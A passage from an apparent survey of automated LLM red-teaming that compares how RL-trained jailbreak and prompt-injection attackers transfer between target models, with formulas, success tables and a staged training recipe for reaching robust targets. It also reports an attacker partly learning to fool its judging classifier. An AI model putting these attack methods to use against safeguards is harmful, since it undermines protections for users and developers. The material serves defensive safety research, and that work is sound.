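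Transfer from a single target is more striking for multi-turn jailbreaks. *MJ* (2026) trained an attacker against gpt-oss-20b alone, then tested it without further training on GPT-4.1-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Its success rate on each averaged about 98% across three sets of requests and three judges, with several attempts allowed per request. Strong transfer therefore doesn't require training against a diverse pool of models, but the result can't show that diversity is useless, because a rate this close to 100% leaves almost no room for improvement. The choice of training target may matter more here than the number of targets, since gpt-oss-20b resisted most of the single-turn attacks that *Not All Turns Matter* tried on it.

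A fairer test would change the size of the pool while keeping the method the same. An older study did this for image jailbreaks, which are pictures optimised to make a model that accepts images give harmful answers. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that transfer to most new targets improved as the number of attacked models rose from one to two to eight, and was close to perfect with eight. The attacked models were all very similar to the target. Images optimised against eight other models still failed completely on one target, which had been trained in two stages.

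The images in this study were optimised with gradients, not produced by a trained attacker, so the numbers may not carry over to language-model attackers. Still, the study suggests that a larger pool helps mainly with targets that resemble the models in it. Liao and Sun's text-jailbreak generators are a closer comparison, and training them on a second model barely helped on the only new target. The pool OpenAI describes for GPT-Red consists of OpenAI's own models, so it may be less diverse than the number of defenders suggests.

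### New goals and new targets

An attacker can also be general in the goals it pursues, which is different from working on many models. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) wanted an attacker that could pursue goals it had never seen in training. They described each goal in words in the attacker's input. A much larger model then supplied specific examples, possible disguises for the request and five yes-or-no questions for judging the result. A new goal therefore requires only a new description.

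They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 15 goals, most of which involved abusive or sexual content. The held-out goals were quite different and included malware, code that exploits a software flaw, and programs that import packages that don't exist. Some of these are mistakes rather than requests a model would refuse, so the test covers more than jailbreaks. The success rates below are averages over the goals.

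| Attacker | Training goals | New goals |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.9% | 20.9% |
| Best version on validation tests | 85% | 29.4% |
| Best version trained against Qwen3-8B | not given | 37.8% |

A language model scored the results on the training goals, while fixed detection programs scored those on new goals, so the columns aren't directly comparable. Training helped in both columns, but much less on new goals. On some of the new goals, success peaked after one pass through the training data and then fell, while results on the training goals kept improving. Some new goals had a success rate of zero because the larger model's examples had drifted away from what the detector was built to detect.

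Padmakumar and colleagues varied the test case $z$ in the objective $\mathbb{E}_{M}\,\mathbb{E}_{z}[r_M(z,p)]$ between training and testing. An attacker shared across models must also cope with changes in the target $M$. The researchers built each attacker for many goals but trained it against a single target, either Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-12B or Mixtral-8x22B, and its input described the goal but not the target model.

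The attackers had uneven results when tested on models other than their training targets. On the training goals, attackers trained against other models transferred less well to Gemma than to Qwen, but this pattern didn't hold for the new goals. An attacker's success on a new goal is therefore poor evidence that it will work against a new model.

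## Training a shared attacker further on a new target

An attacker that works on some models has already learned a good deal about writing attacks, even if most of its prompts fail on the next model. Its builders don't have to choose between using it unchanged and starting again from an untrained model. They can keep its weights and train it further on the new target. If $\phi_0$ stands for the weights of the existing attacker, $\mathcal A$ for the training algorithm and $D$ for the training cases, the new attacker is

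$$\phi_M=\mathcal A(\phi_0;\,M,\,D)$$

The outcome is a target-specific attacker, but its training begins with prompts that sometimes work.

Two older methods did something similar. AdvPrompter did better on Llama-2 after training on suffixes for Vicuna, and Lee and colleagues adapted an attacker by rescoring its stored prompts on the new target. But rescoring can only select from existing prompts. If none of them works on the new target, the attacker has nothing to imitate, and reinforcement learning has the same problem when every attempt fails. Recent work on prompt injection addresses this problem.

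### Training on a weak and a strong target together

In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained a prompt-injection attacker on an easy-to-attack Llama model and then continued training it on GPT-4o, but the reward stayed near zero. They concluded that the attacker had overfitted to the easy model. However, a few of the attacker's prompts from partway through training on an easy model had also worked on a robust one.

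Their method, RL-Hammer, tries to catch those moments by training on both models at once. If $r_s$ and $r_w$ are 1 or 0 depending on whether a prompt works on the strong and the weak target, the reward is

$$r=\alpha\,r_s+(1-\alpha)\,r_w,\qquad 0<\alpha<1$$

With Llama-3.1-8B as the weak target and GPT-4o as the strong one, the attacker succeeded in 98 of 100 injection tests on GPT-4o, while an attacker trained on the Llama model alone succeeded in none.

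Joint training still depends on some prompts for the weak target happening to work on the strong one. If no prompt ever works on the strong target, $r_s$ is always zero and the reward is just $(1-\alpha)r_w$. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the constant factor, so the attacker trains only on the weak model.

### Making more of rare successes

Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, kept a single target and changed GRPO instead. They saw that when successes are rare, the attacker settles into repetitive prompts before it finds a good approach, and the many failures outweigh the few successes in each update.

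PISmith counters the first problem with a bonus for varied output. The bonus applies only when variety falls below a set level, since a permanent one would push the attacker towards gibberish, and it is largest when few prompts succeed. For the second problem, PISmith multiplies the advantage of every successful prompt by

$$\gamma(\bar r)=1+(\gamma_{\max}-1)\,\max\!\Big(0,\;\frac{\tau_r-\bar r}{\tau_r}\Big)$$

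where $\bar r$ is the mean reward and $\tau_r$ is the level below which successes count as rare. With $\gamma_{\max}=5$, a very rare success counts almost five times as much as it would in GRPO.

The team tested this on Meta-SecAlign-8B, the Llama model with extra training against prompt injection. Averaged over 13 benchmarks, a single attempt succeeded 5% of the time with plain GRPO, 9% with only the extra weight on successes, 57% with only the variety bonus, and 87% with both. RL-Hammer reached 48%. The two changes work best together because the attacker has to find successful prompts before extra weight on them can help.

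For the same reason, PISmith can't help an attacker that never succeeds. The variety bonus can keep the attacker's prompts varied, but it doesn't indicate which of them are promising.

### A sequence of increasingly robust targets

*Climbing the Hill*, from September 2026, addresses the cases where PISmith stops working. Yin and colleagues kept the algorithm and changed only the target. Their attacker was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, and each training stage started from the previous stage's weights. They required every stage to begin with some success, so that at least a minimum share of the groups contained both successes and failures.

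Estimating that share precisely isn't necessary. The team suggests a cheaper test:

1. Freeze the current attacker and try it on the possible next targets, using the training cases.
2. Choose the most robust target on which it succeeds at least occasionally. If the final target qualifies, choose that.
3. Train against the chosen target with PISmith.
4. Repeat until the attacker has trained on the final target. If it succeeds on none of the candidates, find other candidates.

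They trained on 180 GitHub tasks from AgentDyn, a prompt-injection benchmark, and tested on all 560 of its cases, which also cover shopping and daily life. GPT-5.6-Terra is the more robust of the two final targets.

| Training | Final target | ASR@1 | ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PISmith on the final target alone | GPT-5.6-Luna | 0% | 0% |
| RL-Hammer, with Llama-3.1-8B as the weak target | GPT-5.6-Luna | 0% | 0% |
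| GPT-4o-mini, then Luna | GPT-5.6-Luna | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5-nano, then Luna | GPT-5.6-Luna | 66.3% | 87.5% |
| PISmith on the final target alone | GPT-5.6-Terra | 0% | 0% |
| RL-Hammer, with Llama-3.1-8B as the weak target | GPT-5.6-Terra | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano, then Terra | GPT-5.6-Terra | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, then Luna, then Terra | GPT-5.6-Terra | 18.3% | 45.0% |

Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-5-nano as the first target raised ASR@10 on Luna from 1.4% to 87.5%. Both models are weak compared with Luna, but GPT-5-nano is harder to attack. In the PISmith experiments on AgentDojo, another benchmark of agent tasks, Yin and colleagues had a single-attempt success rate of 62% on GPT-4o-mini and 24% on GPT-5-nano. The attacker trained first on GPT-4o-mini apparently learned a crude style of attack that robust models already reject, while the one trained first on GPT-5-nano learned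 a different approach, which the later stages refined. This explanation rests on one test case, for which the team compared what each attacker wrote.

The pre-stage test explains the Terra results well. After training on GPT-5-nano alone, the attacker failed in all 1,800 attempts on Terra, ten for each training task. After the Luna stage, it succeeded in 1.9% of attempts (about 34) and on 6.1% of tasks (about 11). Although about 94% of tasks still gave no signal, training from that point raised ASR@10 across all the training tasks from 6.1% to 58.3%.

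If the attempts were independent, zero successes in 1,800 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.17%. The direct move from GPT-5-nano to Terra ended with a success rate slightly above zero, so the attacker must have found a few successes during training, but too few to improve much.

The headline 45.0% includes successes on tasks that were also in the training set. On the other two subjects together, ASR@10 against Terra was about 39%. On AgentDojo, which was not used in training, it was 29.9%. Both are well below 58.3%, but the untrained attacker scored zero on AgentDojo. Terra's reasoning effort made little difference. ASR@10 on AgentDyn fell from 48.4% at low effort to 43.6% at high effort.

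The three-stage attacker also had more training than the two-stage one. The experiment doesn't include a version that spent the extra stage on GPT-5-nano, so it can't rule out that a longer first stage would have helped. The pre-stage test makes that less likely, since the Luna stage produced the successes that the Terra stage needed.

### Reusing the attacker on six other models

Yin and colleagues then tested attacker transfer by having the attacker from the end of the Terra stage write new prompts for six models it had never trained on. They again measured this with prompt injection on AgentDyn.

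| New target | ASR@1 | ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 71.4% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B-SecOPD | 49.0% | 87.1% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Muse-Spark-1.2 | 14.2% | 35.5% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | 6.6% | 21.8% |

Without attack training, the same 4-billion-parameter model scored zero on five of these targets and had an ASR@10 of 0.2% on Muse-Spark-1.2, a Meta model. SecOPD, a defence designed to resist attackers that adapt to it, stopped the untrained attacker completely but offered much less protection against an attacker trained on other models.

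On GPT-6-Luna, a newer OpenAI model, the attacker did slightly better than on Terra itself, but its ASR@10 was 80.0% on the GitHub tasks and only 15.0% on the shopping tasks. All the training tasks were about GitHub, so it isn't clear how much of the attacker's weakness on new models comes from the models and how much from the narrow training set. A broader set might have helped, since adding a second source of training tasks in the PISmith experiments raised ASR@10 on AgentDojo from 38% to 75% against GPT-5-nano.

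The results also show that success against one model doesn't guarantee success against another from the same developer. GPT-5.6-Sol is in the same family as Terra but is more robust, and the attacker's ASR@10 on it was 7.3%. The team didn't have the budget to train against Sol. By their rule, that training should work, because the attacker's ASR@10 on the GitHub tasks is already 16.7%, compared with 6.1% at the start of the Terra stage.

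### Continuing the training on Muse-Spark

The team tested whether a new target needs a whole new training sequence by training the Terra attacker for one more stage on Muse-Spark-1.2, with the same GitHub tasks. They then tried the resulting attacker on Muse-Spark-1.3, which Meta says is more resistant to prompt injection, without training on that version.

| Attacker | Muse-Spark-1.2 ASR@1 | Muse-Spark-1.2 ASR@10 | Muse-Spark-1.3 ASR@1 | Muse-Spark-1.3 ASR@10 |
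|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra stage | 14.2% | 35.5% | 6.7% | 22.0% |
| After the extra stage | 61.9% | 82.3% | 45.4% | 73.9% |

On the shopping and daily-life tasks, ASR@10 against Muse-Spark-1.2 rose from about 31% to about 74%, so memorising the training tasks can't account for the improvement.

Specialising on this model therefore gained about 47 points, whether the attacker had one attempt or ten. This large gain probably overstates the advantage of a specialised attacker over a shared one. Before the extra stage, the attacker had trained on three OpenAI models in turn, ending with Terra, so it wasn't a shared attacker in the full sense. It had also had one stage less training. A proper comparison would give a shared attacker the same amount of extra training, spread over a pool of models. The 47 points do measure the benefit of continuing to train an attacker that already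 partly works, which is useful to a developer deciding whether to adapt an old attacker to a new model.

A jailbreak comparison by Wen and colleagues points in the same direction but is even less controlled. On GPT-4o, RL-Hammer succeeded on 99% of requests, while Jailbreak-R1 succeeded on 10% with one attempt and 47% with ten. RL-Hammer trains against its target and Jailbreak-R1 was used ready-made, but the methods also differ in many other ways.

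### Why specialising can help on related models

The extra stage improved the attacker almost as much on Muse-Spark-1.3 as on the version it trained on. A short calculation shows why this can happen. Suppose training makes a small step of size $\eta$ in the direction that most improves success on $M$. Success on another model $M'$ then changes to approximately

$$J_{M'}\big(\phi+\eta\nabla J_M(\phi)\big)\approx J_{M'}(\phi)+\eta\,\nabla J_M(\phi)\cdot\nabla J_{M'}(\phi)$$

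The last term is positive if the same changes to the attacker help on both models, and negative if changes that help on one hurt on the other. Successive versions of a model usually share much of their training, so they are likely to have similar weaknesses, and training the attacker against one often improves it against the other. The Terra stage also fits this, since it raised ASR@10 on Luna from 87.5% to 93.8% although the attacker was no longer training on Luna.

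The formula applies only to small steps. After many of them, the attacker can still end up repeating one trick that fails on the target's next version, as Lee and colleagues' collapsed attacker did.

Wen and colleagues' injection results show how unreliable family membership is:

- An RL-Hammer attacker trained against Meta-SecAlign-8B succeeded 98% of the time on that model and 99% on the 70-billion-parameter version.
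- One trained against GPT-5-mini succeeded 92% of the time there and never on GPT-5.
- One trained on both GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 reached 72% on GPT-5, but only 29% on GPT-5-mini.

In the last case, adding a closely related model apparently lowered the attacker's score on GPT-5-mini by 63 points. Part of this drop could be luck, because reinforcement learning can settle on different strategies in different runs, as Wen and colleagues observed. Still, the result shows that an attacker can improve on one member of a model family while getting worse on another.

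Yin and colleagues didn't test the new attacker on Terra, GPT-6-Luna or the other earlier targets, so it is unknown whether the Muse-Spark stage made the attacker less effective against models other than Meta's. Someone who needs to test many models would be wise to keep the old weights.

### Updating the attacker during the attack

*Red-TTT* (October 2026) trains its attacker during the attack. The attacker gets 120 attempts at each harmful request, in 15 rounds of eight. After each round, the method scores the target's replies and updates a small set of extra weights once, leaving the attacker's original weights unchanged. It discards these updates before each new request or target.

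A yes-or-no reward would be zero in most rounds, so the method uses a graded one:

$$r=\rho\,d+2p+0.3\,e$$

Here $p$ is a trained classifier's estimate of the probability that the reply does what the request asked for. The score $d$ measures how convincing and specific the reply is, and $\rho$ reduces that score if the prompt has drifted from the request. The small term $e$ rewards any longer reply that isn't a refusal.

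An attack with 120 attempts needs only one success, so raising the average reward isn't quite the right aim. In round $k$, counting from zero, prompt $i$ in a group of $n$ gets the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{e^{\beta_k r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta_k r_j}}-\frac1n,\qquad \beta_k=5\cdot\frac{k+1}{15}$$

Suppose two of eight prompts score 2.0 and 1.5 and the rest score zero. In the first round, their advantages are about 0.08 and 0.05, so the update makes both more likely. In the last round, the same scores give advantages of about 0.80 and −0.05, so the update strongly favours the best prompt and makes the second-best slightly less likely. The method also keeps the best prompt from each earlier round and reuses the top two in later updates, so that a good prompt found by chance isn't lost.

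### The control with equal attempts

The experiment's main control used the same attacker and the same 120 attempts but never updated the weights. The results that follow are averages across three ways of writing the prompts: with an untrained model, with a rewriting method called ReNeLLM, and with the trained attacker Jailbreak-R1.

| Target | 120 attempts, fixed weights | 120 attempts, Red-TTT |
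|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 63.5% | 76.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 42.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70.2% | 86.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 47.2% | 63.7% |
| Average | 55.9% | 72.4% |

Updating the attacker's weights helped in all 12 combinations, by 9 to 23 points. The researchers also tried sampling with fixed weights in one combination, the untrained attacker on Llama-3-8B, and needed about 17 times as many attempts to match Red-TTT.

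Jailbreak-R1 provides the most direct evidence on reusing a shared attacker. Specialising during the attack raised its average success rate over the four targets from 61% to 79%. An attacker without general training beforehand gained about as much, rising from 38% to 57%, but still ended below where Jailbreak-R1 had started. The gains from general training and from specialising therefore seem to add to each other.

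These gains are smaller than they look, because the classifier that judges success also supplies much of the training reward. When the researchers rescored the untrained attacker's results with a Gemini model, the average gain fell from 19 points to 9 under the same instructions and to 7.5 under stricter ones. On gpt-oss-20b, Red-TTT's success rate dropped from 47.5% to 7.5%. The attacker had partly learned to produce replies that the classifier would accept. It still beat the control on every target under both sets of instructions.

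The method also has extra access to the target model, despite the equal number of attempts. It uses the target to grade each reply when calculating $d$, and those requests don't count towards the 120.

Adding weight updates to an attack may achieve nothing unless several details are all right. On Llama-3-8B, the untrained attacker scored 49% with fixed weights and 66% with Red-TTT. Replacing Red-TTT's advantage formula with GRPO's lowered the 66% to 50%, and either removing the stored prompts or using three rounds of 40 attempts lowered it to 46%.

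### Replaying the specialised prompts

The method discards its updates, so only the finished prompts can be reused on another target. The researchers replayed one prompt for each of 200 requests and scored them using only the classifier.

| Replayed on | Written for | Fixed weights | Red-TTT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Llama-3-8B | 24.5% | 29.0% | 4.5 points |
| GPT-4.1-mini | gpt-oss-20b | 19.0% | 25.5% | 6.5 points |
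| gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3-8B | 7.5% | 7.5% | none |

Specialising the attacker to one target didn't make its prompts transfer less often overall, though most prompts from either method failed on the new model. The two improvements were 9 and 13 extra requests out of 200.

Those improvements may have come from more of Red-TTT's prompts working on Llama-3-8B, even if the prompts were no more general. Judged by the classifier alone, the untrained attacker had succeeded against Llama-3-8B on 64.5% of requests with fixed weights and 77.5% with Red-TTT. If the replayed prompts came from that attacker, the successes on GPT-4.1-mini equal about 38% of the original successes with fixed weights and 37% with Red-TTT. A prompt that worked on Llama-3-8B would then have had about the same chance of working on GPT-4.1-mini whether or not the attacker had specialised.

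## Whether attacks made for one chat model work on others

Several studies larger than the Red-TTT replay have tested how well attacks on one model work on another, but they use the word "transfer" for different experiments. Some measure prompt transfer, which reuses the same prompts on the new target, and others measure attacker transfer, in which the same attacker writes new prompts for it. Some papers also report a fresh run, in which researchers restart the attack from scratch on the new target. A fresh run uses nothing from the earlier attack, so a good result shows that the method works on different models, but not that lessons from one model help on the next.

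Let $T(A\to B)$ be the success rate when prompts written for model $A$ are replayed on model $B$. Comparing it with $T(B\to B)$, the success rate of the same attack run directly on $B$, shows how much success an attacker loses by reusing old prompts. $T(A\to A)$ is a less useful baseline, because $B$ may simply be harder to attack than $A$.

All the new results below are for jailbreaks, either of chat models or of agents that use tools.

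### Thirteen attacks replayed on three new models

Xu and colleagues measured how well prompts from 13 jailbreak methods transfer between models. They used each method to write prompts against four source models (DeepSeek-v3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B), then replayed the prompts on Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B and averaged the results. They also averaged the transfer ratio $T(A\to B)/T(A\to A)$, which divides the result on the new model B by the result on the source model A.

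The table shows nine of the methods. Its first and last columns are calculated from the survey's separate results for direct attacks on the source models.

| Attack | Success on source models | Success after transfer | Average of the ratios | Ratio of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Adaptive | 74% | 43% | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| PAP | 48% | 36% | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| ReNeLLM | 79% | 32% | 0.43 | 0.41 |
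| AutoDAN-Turbo | 41% | 30% | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| PAIR | 39% | 28% | 1.34 | 0.73 |
| Flip | 44% | 23% | 1.32 | 0.52 |
| DrAttack | 26% | 11% | 2.62 | 0.44 |
| GPTFuzzer | 50% | 8% | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| CipherChat | 29% | 4% | 0.14 | 0.13 |

LLM-Adaptive, which searches for text that makes the target start its reply by agreeing, transferred best, at about 43%. PAIR, Flip and DrAttack have average ratios above 1, so they seem to do better on the new models than on the ones they attacked first, and for some pairs of models they did. The replayed prompts included some that had failed on the original model, and Xu and colleagues suggest that a prompt that fails on a well-defended model can still work on one with weaker defenses.

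But averaging ratios gives a lot of weight to sources where the attack hardly worked. DrAttack succeeded only 2.5% of the time on Claude. If its prompts had transferred equally well from all four sources, at 11%, the ratio for Claude would be about 4.6, and the average would be about 1.5 even though the other three ratios were below 1. The last column instead divides one average by the other, which gives a ratio well below 1 for all three attacks.

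Some of these methods, including Flip, put every request into a fixed format without using the target model. They produce the same prompts whichever model is the source, so their ratios compare how resistant the models are and don't measure how much less effective prompts become when moved to another model.

The 43% figure is also weak evidence about the best-defended models, because the three new targets are fairly small open models. In direct attacks on ten models, LLM-Adaptive succeeded at least 91% of the time on six and at most 5% of the time on the other four, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-mini.

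### Prompts written for Llama 3

*Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) compares transferred attacks with direct ones. The researchers ran four existing attacks against Llama-3-8B, using 100 harmful requests, and tried the resulting prompts on five other models. They also ran each attack directly on those five models. Three of the five are versions of Llama 3 that other teams had retrained to resist jailbreaks, one with circuit breakers and the other two with forms of adversarial training called LAT and MixAT.

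Each cell gives the success rate of the prompts written for Llama 3, followed by the rate for a direct attack.

| Target | GCG | PGD | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% / 96% | 51% / 68% | 97% / 97% | 66% / 57% |
| Phi-4 Mini | 29% / 97% | 23% / 40% | 0% / 12% | 41% / 33% |
| Llama 3 with LAT | 0% / 20% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 2% | 12% / 14% |
| Llama 3 with circuit breakers | 7% / 8% | 2% / 3% | 2% / 1% | 7% / 7% |
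| Llama 3 with MixAT | 0% / 1% | 0% / 1% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 1% |

GCG succeeded on 70% of requests against Llama 3. The prompts it made for Llama 3 did about as well on Qwen but much worse on Phi, although attacking those two models directly worked almost equally well. Compared with direct attacks, reusing the prompts lowered the success rate by 24 points on Qwen and 68 on Phi, a difference that could not have been predicted from the direct results.

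On these two models, PAIR's replayed prompts did eight or nine points better than a direct attack, though with 100 requests the difference could be luck. PAIR's readable prompts are probably less closely fitted to one model than GCG's gibberish. AutoDAN, which evolves prompts from handwritten jailbreaks, did equally well on Qwen with replayed prompts and with a direct attack. The researchers attribute most of AutoDAN's success to the handwritten starting point, which is the same for every target.

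Against the version of Llama 3 hardened with circuit breakers, reused GCG prompts succeeded 7% of the time and a direct attack 8%, so the prompts transferred with almost no loss. Against the version hardened with LAT, a direct attack succeeded 20% of the time and the reused prompts never did. The prompts failed to transfer in that case even though the source and target models began with the same weights.

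The paper's own attack, Inpainting, generates prompts without using the target model. It relies on a diffusion language model, which can fill in any part of a text, whereas most chat models write from left to right. Given a harmful reply, the diffusion model fills in a prompt that could have led to it. Investigator models learn to do something similar through training.

With 2,000 prompts per request, Inpainting succeeded on 88% of requests against the MixAT version and at least 98% against each of the other models, including Llama 3. The number of attempts doesn't fully explain this success, because Best-of-N, which makes random changes to the request, also had 2,000 attempts and reached 2% on MixAT and 6% on LAT. On GPT-5, which was given little time to reason, Inpainting succeeded on 53% of requests with 100 prompts per request, compared with 4% for GCG prompts written for a Llama model.

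### The dispute over universal triggers

GCG became famous partly because Zou and colleagues reported that its suffixes also worked on models they weren't made for. Meade and colleagues disputed this in a 2024 paper, *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* ("trigger" is another name for such a suffix).

Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025) found in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* that a few suffixes work widely, even when GCG optimises them for only one request on one model. They generated a suffix for each of 50 harmful requests, then tried every suffix on all 50. On Llama-2, the suffixes succeeded on their own requests 34% of the time, while the best single suffix succeeded on 88% of all the requests. Using the best suffix also raised the best transfer rate from 22% to 82% on one version of Mistral and from 50% to 94% on Vicuna, but transfer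 to Llama-2 and Llama-3 stayed fairly low.

These results are consistent with the view that most suffixes transfer badly. By the team's count, fewer than 10% of the suffixes were widely effective. They found the best suffix for a given target by trying all 50 on it, and they scored that suffix on the same requests they had used to choose it. An attacker with one try who couldn't test suffixes first would do much worse.

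A suffix made for one request can work better on others, which is strange because a perfect optimiser would always do at least as well on the original. Huang and colleagues found that GCG's results vary a lot between runs, so trying 50 suffixes gives 50 chances to find an unusually effective one. Suffixes made for some requests were also reliably better than those made for others.

Huang and colleagues suspected that the best suffixes switch off refusal in general instead of forcing one particular opening to the reply. Earlier research had found that chat models represent refusal as a direction in their internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads. They therefore added a penalty for activity along that direction to the search objective, and called the new objective IRIS. Both versions below attacked Llama-3, using each suffix only on the request it was made for.

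| Target | GCG | GCG with IRIS |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 (attacked directly) | 2% | 58% |
| Vicuna | 12% | 82% |
| Mistral v0.1 | 44% | 90% |
| Mistral v0.2 | 8% | 90% |
| Llama-2 | 0% | 8% |

IRIS greatly improved transfer to three of the four new models, but it also made the attack much stronger on Llama-3. The results therefore don't show whether suppressing refusal makes suffixes more general or just stronger.

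Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4o with a single suffix on new requests. Adding IRIS raised the success rate from 2% to 22% for GCG and from 56% to 76% for AutoDAN. The choice of search method mattered more than adding IRIS, since AutoDAN without IRIS did much better than GCG with it.

### A learned policy moved between Mistral and Llama 3

Prompt transfer can fail even when the attacker has learned something general, because the old prompts stay the same when the target changes. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, from April 2026, tested transferring the attacker instead of its prompts. A small neural network learns to choose the instructions for an unchanged Mixtral 8x7B attacker. For each attempt, the network scores 500 random combinations of a harmful request and a tactic and passes the highest-scoring one to the attacker. It then learns from whether Llama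 Guard 2 judges the attack successful.

The researchers trained one version of the network to explore widely and another to concentrate on what worked. They trained each version on 10,000 attempts against either Mistral-7B or Llama-3-70B, then had it make 5,000 attempts against the other model without retraining.

| Target | Version | Random choice | Trained on this target | Trained on the other model |
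|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Exploring | 25.2% | 36.3% | 31.2% |
| Mistral-7B | Concentrating | 25.2% | 56.7% | 55.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | Exploring | 8.8% | 15.5% | 18.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | Concentrating | 8.8% | 45.0% | 25.4% |

Every transferred network beat random choice. The concentrating version lost almost nothing when it moved from Llama-3 to Mistral, but when it moved from Mistral to Llama-3, it was 20 points behind the network trained on Llama-3. The researchers point out that the move to Llama-3 still nearly tripled the random success rate, so training on an easy model can help find weaknesses in a harder one.

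The comparison favors the transferred networks, which had already finished training. The figures for networks trained on the same target average over the whole training run, including early attempts when the network had learned very little. This probably helps explain how the exploring version trained on Mistral outperformed the one trained on Llama-3 itself.

The networks also choose which harmful requests to make. A network can raise its success rate by avoiding topics that the target refuses, and this will also help against another model that refuses similar topics. The researchers found that the concentrating version narrowed its range of requests much more than its range of tactics. Their HarmBench test fixes the requests, but it covers only networks attacking the model they trained against, so it can't show how much of the transferred success comes from writing better attacks.

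### Replaying attacks on agents

*T-MAP* (2026) describes a search for jailbreaks of agents that use tools such as email, a web browser or a code runner. The user's prompt asks for the harmful action, so these are not prompt injections. The search keeps the best prompts found so far for each combination of eight types of harm and eight styles of attack. It rewrites them using records of why earlier attempts failed and which sequences of tool calls worked. An attack counts as fully successful only if the agent completes the harmful action.

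The researchers ran a new search on each of nine models, with a code runner as the tool. Their method beat two simpler ones on every model. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 still refused relatively often, while Gemini-3-Flash, Kimi-K2.5 and GLM-5 were much easier to attack.

They measured prompt transfer separately by replaying attacks found on GPT-5.2. These worked on most of the other models, and best on GPT-OSS-120B, which also comes from OpenAI. Two choices made the test easier to pass. The researchers replayed only attacks that had fully succeeded on GPT-5.2, whereas Xu and colleagues included failures. The researchers also ran each prompt five times and counted it as successful if any run worked, so a prompt that works 20% of the time on a new model would pass 67% of the time.

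They didn't test whether the attacker transfers to other models. That test would have required writing new attacks using the record of tool calls from the original search, which holds most of the information the search gains apart from the prompts.

### Different weaknesses in Opus 4.8 and Fable 5

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models with fresh attacks. The first round covered Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and a second round some months later added Fable 5.1. The attackers were open models that had their safety training removed and weren't trained on the targets. Franco used 7,826 harmful requests and counted a jailbreak only if at least four of five judge models agreed.

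Two methods, TAP and PAP, ran in full on all three models. TAP adapts to the target's replies, while PAP writes one persuasive prompt and gets no feedback.

| Method and cases counted | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, all requests | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| PAP, all requests | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| TAP, only where the target replied | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| PAP, only where the target replied | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

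Fable 5 often returned an empty response. Counting only requests that got a reply, TAP was about equally successful on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, but PAP was more than four times as successful on Opus 4.8. Both models faced the same attacker, and PAP couldn't adapt to either, so the difference in PAP's success must come mainly from the models. An attacker that can learn from replies, such as TAP, seems to depend less on finding one style that works on every model.

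The models also had different weak subjects. Across the two methods, attacks asking for help exploiting software flaws succeeded 21.9% of the time on Opus 4.8 and never on either Fable model. Fable 5.1 was weakest on psychological manipulation, where 45.6% of attacks succeeded, while Fable 5 was the weakest of the three on misinformation. A collection of jailbreaks found on Opus would therefore include many on subjects where the Fable models are strong.

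This evidence against prompt transfer is indirect because Franco did not replay any prompts on another model. It fits OpenAI's finding that attacks found on one of GPT-Red's nine defenders often worked less well on the others. The results for Fable 5.1 are less certain because the second round used a newer, possibly stronger attacker. The study therefore can't show exactly how much less robust Fable 5.1 is than Fable 5.

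### Shared training data

Attacks may transfer because language models learn from much the same text and so broadly agree on which prompts lead to which replies. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* formalizes this explanation. Let $q$ be the distribution of prompts and replies that the models have in common, and $y$ the harmful reply the attacker wants. The attacker draws prompts from an approximation of $q(p\mid y)$, the distribution of prompts $p$ given that reply, with an error of at most $\varepsilon_1$. The target's replies differ from those under $q$ by at most $\varepsilon_2$. Both errors are total variation distances, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

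If $S_\tau$ is the set of prompts whose average harmfulness score under $q$ is at least $\tau$, then the chance $\alpha$ that one prompt reaches that score on the target satisfies

$$\alpha\;\ge\;q(S_{\tau+\varepsilon_2}\mid y)-\varepsilon_1$$

The target can lower a prompt's average score by at most $\varepsilon_2$, so prompts that start at least $\varepsilon_2$ above $\tau$ still reach it. The attacker's own error then reduces the probability of success by at most $\varepsilon_1$. Even if $\alpha$ were only 0.2%, 2,000 independent prompts would give a 98% chance of at least one success.

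The bound doesn't depend on the target model, as long as that model stays close to $q$. This may explain why Inpainting's prompts work on so many models, while GCG's prompts, fitted to the peculiarities of one model, often fail on others. Two diffusion models trained on less text also did worse against the hardened versions of Llama 3, as this explanation predicts. But one of them was first trained as an ordinary left-to-right model, so the amount of text wasn't the only difference.

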